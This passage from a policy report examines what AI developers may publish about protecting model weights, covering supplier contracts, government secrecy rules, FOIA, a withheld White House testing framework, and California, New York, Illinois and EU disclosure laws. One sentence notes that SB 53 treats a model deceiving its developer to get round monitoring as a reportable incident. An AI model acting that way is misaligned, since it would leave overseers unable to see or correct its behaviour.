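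Naming suppliers can create a security problem as well as a contractual one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list cloud providers, workplace software makers, security tools with access to code, and contractors among the possible routes to a developer's secrets. An attacker who can't breach the developer's own network might try a named supplier instead.

These duties are real, but limited in two ways. First, a confidentiality agreement normally covers what the supplier disclosed, and perhaps the terms of the contract, but not the developer's own rules, such as how many of its employees can copy the weights. Anthropic's Jason Clinton said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. That could explain why he didn't describe a particular cloud provider's controls, but it wouldn't prevent Anthropic from saying whether its definition of an insider includes cloud providers' staff.

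Second, the companies wrote these agreements and can change them. A developer can ask a supplier for permission to publish a summary, or negotiate that right when it renews the contract. Similarly, cloud providers typically share a detailed "SOC 2" audit report on their controls in confidence, and some publish a shorter "SOC 3" report.

It is less clear whether SB 53 lets a developer redact a supplier's secrets from the documents it has to publish. In a post for the *American University Business Law Review*, Martinez points out that the law allows redactions to protect the developer's own trade secrets or to comply with federal or state law. The law doesn't specifically mention other companies' trade secrets. A developer could argue that redacting a supplier's secret is necessary to comply with trade-secret law. This argument is weaker if the information is confidential only under a contract.

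Many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires, but Martinez warns that this exception probably doesn't cover disclosures that SB 53 merely permits. She adds that the right to redact applies only to published documents, so a developer presumably can't use it for reports it sends only to the state. A developer might breach a contract by redacting too little or break SB 53 by redacting too much. Martinez recommends that companies rewrite their agreements to allow the disclosures that SB 53 requires or permits, and perhaps give suppliers notice first.

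A developer can usually describe its own practices without revealing its suppliers' secrets. For example, it can say that it checks its cloud providers' physical security every year.

### When a security claim becomes evidence

Publishing a specific claim about security can create legal risk even if the claim reveals no secrets. If the claim is false, customers, investors or regulators may use it as evidence that the company deceived them. In 2020, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the video-call company Zoom of promising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. Zoom settled the case.

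Vague claims about security are legally safer than specific ones, as a case against the software company SolarWinds showed. In 2023, after Russian hackers had used SolarWinds software to get into the networks of US government agencies and other customers, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company for misleading investors about its security. The judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and found that general praise of the company's security in press releases and blog posts was too vague to count as fraud. But he let the SEC pursue its claim about a web page that made specific statements about passwords and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

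Silence can carry even less legal risk than a vague statement. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue under a major anti-fraud rule over an omission unless it made a statement misleading. A lawyer who wants to reduce a developer's legal risk might therefore prefer "we take security seriously" to "at least two people approve every copy of our weights", and prefer no statement to either.

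This explains why companies are vague, but it is a poor justification, because a company can avoid most of the risk by checking its claims and stating their limits. "All our staff use hardware security keys" is false if one contractor lacks one. "On 1 June, 98 per cent of staff accounts required a hardware key" is more informative and, if the company has counted properly, easier to defend. SB 53 takes a similar approach. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

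### OpenAI's silence about its 2023 breach

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed its board, but didn't tell the public or the FBI.

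According to the newspaper's sources, executives said they didn't announce the breach because the hacker hadn't stolen information about customers or partners. They also said they didn't consider it a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

Neither ground involves trade secrets or a risk that an announcement would have helped another attacker. OpenAI could have announced that someone had read internal discussions without repeating anything in them, and its silence did nothing to recover what the hacker had taken. OpenAI might have needed time to close the gap and find out what was missing, but that would justify a delay of only weeks or perhaps months.

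The first ground helps answer whether OpenAI owed customers a warning about their data, but not whether the company can protect its technology, which the public also has an interest in knowing. The second ground relies on a belief about who the hacker was, and a private individual can still sell stolen information to a government.

OpenAI's silence about the breach most obviously protected its reputation. That doesn't prove executives stayed silent for that reason, and the reported grounds don't mention it. The silence lasted only about 15 months, and when the news came out, OpenAI had to explain the secrecy as well as the breach.

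A company might reply that if it reports its breaches and its rivals don't, customers will wrongly think it is less secure than its rivals. This is unfair, and a good argument for making every developer report by the same rules, but it doesn't show that customers are better off knowing less about all of them.

### Whether disclosure can pay

Publishing audited information can also benefit a company commercially. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their products often have reason to, because buyers become suspicious of sellers who stay silent.

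Suppose five AI companies would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 in a reliable security audit, and customers assume that every silent company has the average score of the silent group. This average is 50 at first, so the two best companies gain by publishing their scores. The average for the other three is 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. The average then falls to 20, so the company with 30 also publishes. Only the worst company is then silent, so customers assume its true score of 10 and it gains nothing by staying silent.

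Customers may care much more about their own data than about the weights, and they have no common audit score to compare. They also can't treat silence as a bad sign when a company can plausibly say it is protecting itself from attackers. That explanation would be less convincing if the company withheld only which kinds of attacker an auditor had tested for, since disclosing this would tell attackers little.

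Audits can also reduce legal risk by catching false claims before a company publishes them. Some laws also protect companies that have good security. Since 2018, an Ohio law has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over stolen personal data if their security reasonably followed a recognised standard. The law doesn't cover stolen weights, but legislators could create a similar defence for AI developers.

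On the other hand, an audit leaves a written record of every weakness it finds, and a developer may fear that a frank one would help people sue it after a theft. In 2020, a court ordered Capital One to hand over the security firm Mandiant's report on a data breach to customers who were suing over it, although the bank had argued that the report was protected legal work. The best protection is to fix the problems the audit finds, because unrepaired weaknesses would look far worse in court than repaired ones.

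## When does information shared with governments or other companies have to stay secret?

A company can disclose its own trade secrets, but it can't waive a duty of secrecy it owes to someone else. Whether it has such a duty depends mainly on where the information came from. A government can restrict a company from disclosing what it tells the company, but a company can usually still publish facts about its own security after sharing them with a government. For joint research and warnings between rivals, the duty mostly depends on what the parties agreed.

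### What a government tells a company

Classification imposes the strictest duty of secrecy. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets US officials classify information if they can reasonably expect its release to damage national security. They classify it as Confidential if they expect "damage", Secret if they expect "serious damage" and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage".

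To see classified information, an employee needs a security clearance (an official finding that they are trustworthy), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a work-related need for that information. A company that keeps classified material on its premises needs its own clearance, which US rules forbid it to use in advertising. The duty of secrecy continues after a leak, so a cleared employee must not confirm classified information even if a newspaper has published it.

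Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A developer's count of the employees who can copy its weights doesn't become classified just because the company reports it to an agency. The few exceptions include some information about nuclear weapons and inventions under a patent secrecy order. Officials can't classify something to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, and they normally have to set an end date no more than 25 years away.

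Government help could bring more of a company's own security under these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 tells defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. This work could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. RAND thought SL5 would probably require such help. A company that accepts it may be unable to describe parts of its own defences because an agency designed or commissioned them.

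Many government warnings are unclassified but carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST, an international association of security-response teams, maintains the labels, and the current version dates from 2022.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who received it, such as those at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
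| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as security teams at other AI developers, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If only the head of security attended a briefing labelled RED, she can tighten access to the weights but can't tell her engineers why. The sender can agree to wider sharing, so she would do well to ask for an AMBER version.

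The labels are a convention. Ignoring one isn't in itself a crime, but an agency might stop sending warnings to a company that did. A contract can make a label binding. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can too, because it requires a company that receives threat information to respect the sender's lawful restrictions on it.

During an investigation, FBI agents may ask a company to say nothing about a suspected insider. The request isn't normally binding, but the company has good reason to agree for a while, since publicity could lead the suspect to destroy evidence. A court order can require silence, and so can a national security letter, which is a demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval.

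US rules for publicly traded companies limit how long disclosure can be delayed. These companies must normally disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. The attorney general can postpone this for 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A second postponement can add 30 days, and a third can add 60 in extraordinary national security cases. Any delay beyond these 120 days needs a special order from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

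### What a company tells a government

When a company shares information with the government, the rules mostly restrict what the government does with its copy. These rules matter because the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, including records that companies sent them.

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For 45 years, many courts asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the owner always needs that assurance.

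This test is much easier to meet than the definition of a trade secret. A poor score in a security test may be worthless to a rival, but an agency could still treat it as confidential if the company never publishes such scores and the agency promised to keep it private. Since 2016, an agency has also had to foresee some harm from releasing a record in order to withhold it. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court accepted harm to the company's commercial or financial interests as enough.

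None of this prevents the company from publishing the score. Exemption 4 can cover the score only while the company keeps it private, so a company that cites the exemption as its reason for staying silent has cause and effect backwards.

A 2002 law created stronger protection for a narrower category, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). A company can voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security information about critical infrastructure security if it isn't customarily public. If the department accepts the information as PCII, agencies can't release it under FOIA or state public-records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

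The US government's 2024 list of 16 critical-infrastructure sectors didn't include AI, but it did include information technology, so a developer could argue that its data centres qualify as critical infrastructure. The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) rules apply only to the company's submission. They don't bind a journalist who learns the same fact from a former employee, or a regulator who obtains it under separate powers. Reports that companies have to file under state and EU AI laws have their own confidentiality rules.

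### Is the 2015 information-sharing law still in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force on 4 December 2026 but due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it again. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November, let it lapse after 30 January 2026 and renewed it retroactively on 3 February (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). The February renewal changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*.

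The latest extension came in a stopgap funding bill. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) names Senator Rand Paul, who has concerns about free speech, as the main obstacle to a lasting renewal. The House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

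Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that negotiators were still working on the defence bill at the start of December, and that party leaders were considering combining it with government funding. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* described separate talks on extending funding into late March. Earlier funding laws extended the Act, so this one might too.

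The Act protects "cyber threat indicators", such as a method of getting past a security control, and "defensive measures", such as a rule for detecting an attack. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that sharing them doesn't waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege, and that public-records laws don't apply to the shared information. Federal agencies can use it mainly for cybersecurity, but also to pursue some crimes, including espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

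A developer's account of how someone tried to copy its weights could easily qualify for this protection. The number of employees who have passed its background checks probably wouldn't, because it describes neither a threat nor a way of stopping one. Before sharing information, the company must also remove personal details that it knows aren't directly related to the threat. This could be difficult in an insider case, where the suspect's job and habits may be part of the evidence.

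The Act's protection makes private sharing safer, but it doesn't require a company to keep its own information secret. If the protection lapses, companies could become more cautious about telling the government anything.

### Who may publish the results of joint work?

Government institutes that test AI models produce their own findings, often using confidential access from companies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this work. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier developer.

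Governments and companies could still publish some findings. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes published joint reports on their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day, so it could publish the government's finding without revealing an unrepaired weakness.

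The UK government has published its 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. They are voluntary, have no legal force and describe broad areas of cooperation, so they don't settle who may publish the results of a particular test. The UK AI Security Institute has said it publishes a selection of results and leaves out proprietary or security-sensitive details. Its report of an incident on 4 August 2026 shows that it can also publish unwelcome news about a model.

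People can request more information under the UK's Freedom of Information Act. If the government refuses because of commercial interests or national security, it must consider whether the public interest in release outweighs the public interest in secrecy. A separate exemption for information supplied in confidence doesn't include that step, and neither does Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act.

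The parties could settle publication rights before testing starts. For example, a contract could give the company 30 days to correct factual errors and repair flaws, then allow either side to publish the overall result. Without a clear rule, each side can say that the decision to publish belongs to the other, because the institute's findings draw on the company's information.

### Warnings between rival developers

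Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access, and worrying new capabilities. This would cover, for example, a warning about spies posing as recruiters. The announcement listed the categories but did not disclose the warnings that members send one another.

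As with suppliers' secrets, the duty of confidence covers only what the other company disclosed. If the same fake recruiter approaches engineers at two companies, each company can normally publish what happened to its own staff, but not what the other company reported in confidence.

Rivals also have to avoid sharing information that could weaken competition. US antitrust officials said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, because the details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. The 2015 Act explicitly exempts sharing threat information and defensive measures, but it doesn't allow rivals to fix prices or exchange customer lists or future competitive plans. Developers can warn one another about a recruiter's email address, but they shouldn't discuss what they will pay security engineers next year.

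Antitrust law can also apply to an agreement to withhold information. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which wanted to use the X-rays in deciding which treatments to pay for. AI developers would run a similar risk if they agreed not to tell customers how many people could copy their weights. An agreement to keep one another's warnings confidential is easier to defend, because developers would probably share less without it.

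### The unpublished US framework

The US government has kept secret both what it learns from AI companies and the rules under which they cooperate. On 4 August 2026, White House officials discussed a new framework for assessing the cyber risks of frontier models with several developers. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people who said only participating companies would receive the details. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

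Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is public. It calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers, but it doesn't say the framework has to be classified. Under the framework, a participating company can give the government access to a sufficiently capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the company and the government choose together.

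The framework does require suitable terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure. These terms matter because government staff with access to an unreleased model become potential insiders too. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Outsiders can't judge how well the framework handles this risk while its terms are secret.

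More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, as Semafor first reported (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argued that secrecy favoured the largest developers because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the campaign, had already complained that the public couldn't tell what standards companies had to meet (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*).

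Allen (2026) went further in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, claiming that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. The order itself rules out mandatory licensing or permits. But the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so cooperation may not be entirely voluntary in practice.

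The White House argued that some tests might contain classified information. A spokesperson added that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported. A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy more fully, arguing that the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private, and that there wasn't yet a mature method of certifying safety to reveal. The columnist accepted that secret approval methods don't inspire confidence and that the government doesn't use them for medicines or cars.

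This defence works well for the test questions, because if they were public, a company could train a model to do well on them and a foreign government could learn which capabilities interest US officials. But the defence doesn't explain why the public can't know who takes part, what each side promises or how a company can object to a decision.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies under FOIA on 7 August for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the request was urgent because Congress was about to decide whether to renew the 2015 Act. The administration had said that GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, depended on that law.

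On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's 60-page list.

| Record | Grounds for withholding it |
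|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July (7 pages) | National security (Exemption 1), the 2015 Act (Exemption 3), and privileged communications and advice (Exemption 5) |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority (7 pages) | Exemption 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners (46 pages) | National security, the 2015 Act and confidential commercial information (Exemption 4) |

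Some of these grounds look stronger than others. The government said it had derived the lists of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists, which are a typical example of commercial information. The 2015 Act seems a weaker basis for withholding the framework, because the Act protects threat information and defensive measures that others share with the government, and officials wrote the framework themselves. The framework may include some such information, but that wouldn't obviously justify withholding all seven pages.

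Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark about unclassified material. If officials classified the framework only after the FOIA request, Executive Order 13526 required a senior official to take part in or direct that decision. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

The refusal doesn't by itself prevent the companies from speaking, because FOIA applies only to agencies. A company would need to check whether the framework is classified and what nondisclosure terms it accepted. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither side had to publish test results or say who had taken part. It also reported that OpenAI said it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI evidently felt free to disclose its own participation.

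The White House has since published a separate agreement with six companies, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as one page of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but the accord doesn't reveal the terms of the August framework.

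### An example: a warning about spies

In a hypothetical case, an agency tells a developer that Country X is using fake consultancy offers to recruit the developer's engineers, and labels the warning TLP:AMBER. Two engineers had already reported suspicious offers. After the warning, the developer cuts the number of people who can copy its weights from 40 to 15 and requires two approvals for every copy.

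| Fact | Where it came from | May the company publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Country X is targeting the company's engineers | The agency | Only with the agency's permission |
| The agency gave the company a warning | The agency | It should ask first, because this could reveal what the agency knows |
| Fifteen people can copy the weights, with two approvals for each copy | The company | Yes |
| The number used to be 40 | The company | Yes, although the timing of a sudden cut could hint at the warning |
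| Two engineers reported suspicious offers before the warning | The company and its staff | Usually, if it protects their identities and no binding order forbids it |
| A search based on the agency's clues found a third offer | Both | It should ask first, because the result could reveal the clues |

If the warning were classified, the company could publish the agency's information only after officials had declassified it or approved its release. If the warning were labelled TLP:CLEAR, the company could publish it at once. The company's right to publish its own access limits would be the same in both cases, though it might choose to say "fewer than 20 people" for security reasons.

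If a company cuts the number of people with access to its model weights after a confidential warning from an agency, it can avoid drawing attention to the cut by reporting the number on fixed dates. For example, if it reports every January and July, it can say in July that 15 people have access and that each copy requires two approvals. Readers can judge those limits without knowing what prompted them. But the company shouldn't say that it made the change after "a routine review", because its duty to keep the warning secret doesn't allow it to mislead customers or investors.

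A company also has to answer consistently when journalists ask whether an agency has warned it. If it says "no agency has warned us" in years without a warning and "no comment" after receiving one, the change in answer reveals the warning. It is safer to decline the question every time.

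## What do disclosure laws require, and what do they let companies redact?

California already requires the largest AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027, and Illinois's duty to publish starts a year later. All three states let companies remove details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. The EU relies more on giving its regulator the full text than on publication. None of these rules requires a company to publish its alert settings, the number of people who can copy its weights or the results of its security tests, so a fairly general description can be enough to comply.

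### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

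California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that the framework must cover. The seventh is the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". A framework would therefore be incomplete if it covered only outside hackers, or covered theft but not sabotage.

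SB 53 requires much less on each topic than this list might suggest. The company has to describe how it "approaches" protecting its weights, but the law doesn't mention insider-threat programmes, background checks or any security level. A company could probably comply by writing that it limits access to people who need it, screens them and monitors transfers, if it does these things.

SB 53 also doesn't define "unreleased". The natural reading is that weights remain unreleased until the company lets other people download them, even if customers use the model through the company's servers. This reading fits the text better because SB 53 has a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to others. A company might argue that a model on sale has been released, but that reading would exclude some of the weights most worth stealing.

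An earlier version of SB 53 was more demanding. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), it required a "safety and security protocol" that described "in specific detail" how a developer tested for catastrophic risks, among other things. It also required yearly independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed both requirements before the bill passed. An analysis by the California State Assembly says the change recast protocols as frameworks and simplified the disclosure requirements. The law firm ZwillGen still advises that developers may have to make their published protocols more specific to comply with SB 53. For weight security, though, the final text doesn't require much specificity.

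Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. This requirement could have helped in a dispute like the one over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, where the company narrowed its coverage of insiders shortly before applying the standard. But a change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* alone wouldn't trigger the requirement, because Anthropic treats that policy as voluntary and complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

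Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model. In it, large developers must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. Those other steps could include protecting the model's weights, though the law doesn't say so.

### When a redaction is "necessary"

SB 53 lets a developer redact a document that it publishes under these rules if the redaction is "necessary" for one of five purposes:

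- to protect the developer's trade secrets
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law.

These grounds match the three reasons for silence fairly well. Cybersecurity, public safety and national security cover details that would help attackers. Trade secrets cover part of the commercial reason, and compliance with other laws covers information the company isn't free to release. The grounds don't include embarrassment, fear of lawsuits or a supplier's contractual wishes.

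The word "necessary" should also limit how much a company redacts. Suppose a draft framework says that 37 people can copy the weights. If the exact number would help a spy, the company might have to redact it, but it could still write "fewer than 50". Removing the whole paragraph would be harder to justify. It would be harder still to justify redacting a failed security test after the company has fixed the problem, unless the description would show a rival how to build something or show an attacker where to look for other weaknesses.

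A developer that redacts text must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A note reading "We have removed the threshold for alerts about outgoing data, because an insider could stay below it" would meet the first requirement without revealing the threshold. A black bar marked "confidential" would fall short because confidentiality isn't one of the five grounds for redaction.

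The exception for cases where even an explanation would do harm is reasonable, but it is the easiest part of the clause to abuse. For example, a company that relies on a hidden decoy can't explain what it has removed without revealing the decoy. Outsiders who see an unexplained gap can't tell whether the company had such a reason or simply didn't want to explain.

A redaction can also make the rest of a document misleading. Suppose a framework says "Two people approve every copy of the weights, except when our infrastructure team moves them between data centres". If the company removes everything after the comma, readers will wrongly believe that the rule has no exceptions. SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making them about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt reasonable statements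 made in good faith. The company would do better to write "Two people approve most copies" and say that it has withheld the exceptions.

### Who can object

SB 53 has no procedure for contesting a redaction. A journalist, customer or researcher who thinks a company has removed too much can complain to the state but can't demand the missing text. Private parties also can't sue over non-compliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

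Only California's attorney general can challenge a company's redactions. A large developer risks a civil penalty if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The attorney general could argue that a framework with unnecessary redactions isn't compliant. The state's general investigative powers would probably let the office demand the full text, which probably still exists because of the five-year retention rule. But no official routinely receives that text, so someone would have to suspect a problem before the office asked for it.

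Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the rule covers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Developers might worry more about the publicity of being sued for misleading people about security.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a fair description of the law's text, and the weakness matters especially for security, because reporters and outside researchers can test a public chatbot but can't check internal controls such as approval requirements.

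### Reports that the public won't see

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives two kinds of confidential report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Frontier developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

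These duties may not cover an ordinary theft of weights. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model's weights, or copying or changing them, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company might therefore not have to report that a spy had copied its model's weights and kept them secret. Other parts of the definition cover harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred and a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but neither describes theft. The separate definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter is a little broader, because it also includes thefts that lead to property damage.

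Reports to OES are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Legislators wrote in the law that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. OES must limit access to the summaries of internal risk to staff with a specific need to know. OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

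From 1 January 2027, OES must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The information must be anonymous and aggregated, and it can't include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The public may therefore learn that an incident happened but not at which company, although with so few large developers, a carelessly presented total could still identify it.

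Like Exemption 4 under federal law, the exemption covers only the government's copy of a report and doesn't stop the company from publishing its own account.

### New York's version

As first passed, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required developers to publish a redacted safety and security protocol and let the state attorney general see the unredacted one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This would have addressed the main gap in California's law, because an official could have compared the two versions before anyone complained.

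Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the Act close to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the entire earlier text and replaces it with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

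New York's redaction rules are almost the same as California's. The law firm Davis Polk says redactions must be "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. Developers must also justify their redactions and keep records of them, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Every three months, developers must send summaries of internal risk assessments to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), unless the department agrees to another schedule. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

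The most important difference may be how DFS uses its authority to make and enforce rules, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. DFS might specify what a description of weight security has to contain, or ask for redacted text. It already regulates the cybersecurity of banks and insurers in New York, so it has experience of asking companies for sensitive details. SB 53 gives California's OES no comparable power to add to what frameworks must contain.

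### An auditor who can see the full text in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on 6 July 2026, copies California's list of framework topics and its redaction clause almost word for word. It adds a requirement that, from 2028, each large developer hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including "all unredacted versions" of what the company has published under the Act.

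To protect itself, the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and keep the material confidential, and it may ban copying and limit note-taking. The same precautions would let an official read the material safely, which makes it harder to argue that nobody outside the company can be allowed to see it.

The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction clause, and the auditor must describe any material deviation. An auditor who found that a company had redacted an embarrassing test result by citing cybersecurity should therefore report it, even though the Act doesn't explicitly tell auditors to check redactions. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and say what kind of information it reviewed.

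Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials who ask for access to the report also get it subject to the permitted redactions. In principle, the company could therefore redact a finding that it had redacted too much. The auditor would know, but the Act gives the auditor no clear way to appeal to the state.

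Illinois also exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from its Freedom of Information Act. Since the company normally sends a redacted copy, this exemption seems to matter mainly if the attorney general gets the full report another way, such as in a lawsuit.

An earlier text of the Illinois bill set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and let the attorney general, but not private parties, sue. Companies must report incidents to the state within 72 hours, but Illinois kept California's definition of an incident, which includes a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

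### The EU gives the regulator more and the public less

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. SB 53, by contrast, only requires a company to describe its approach to security and follow it.

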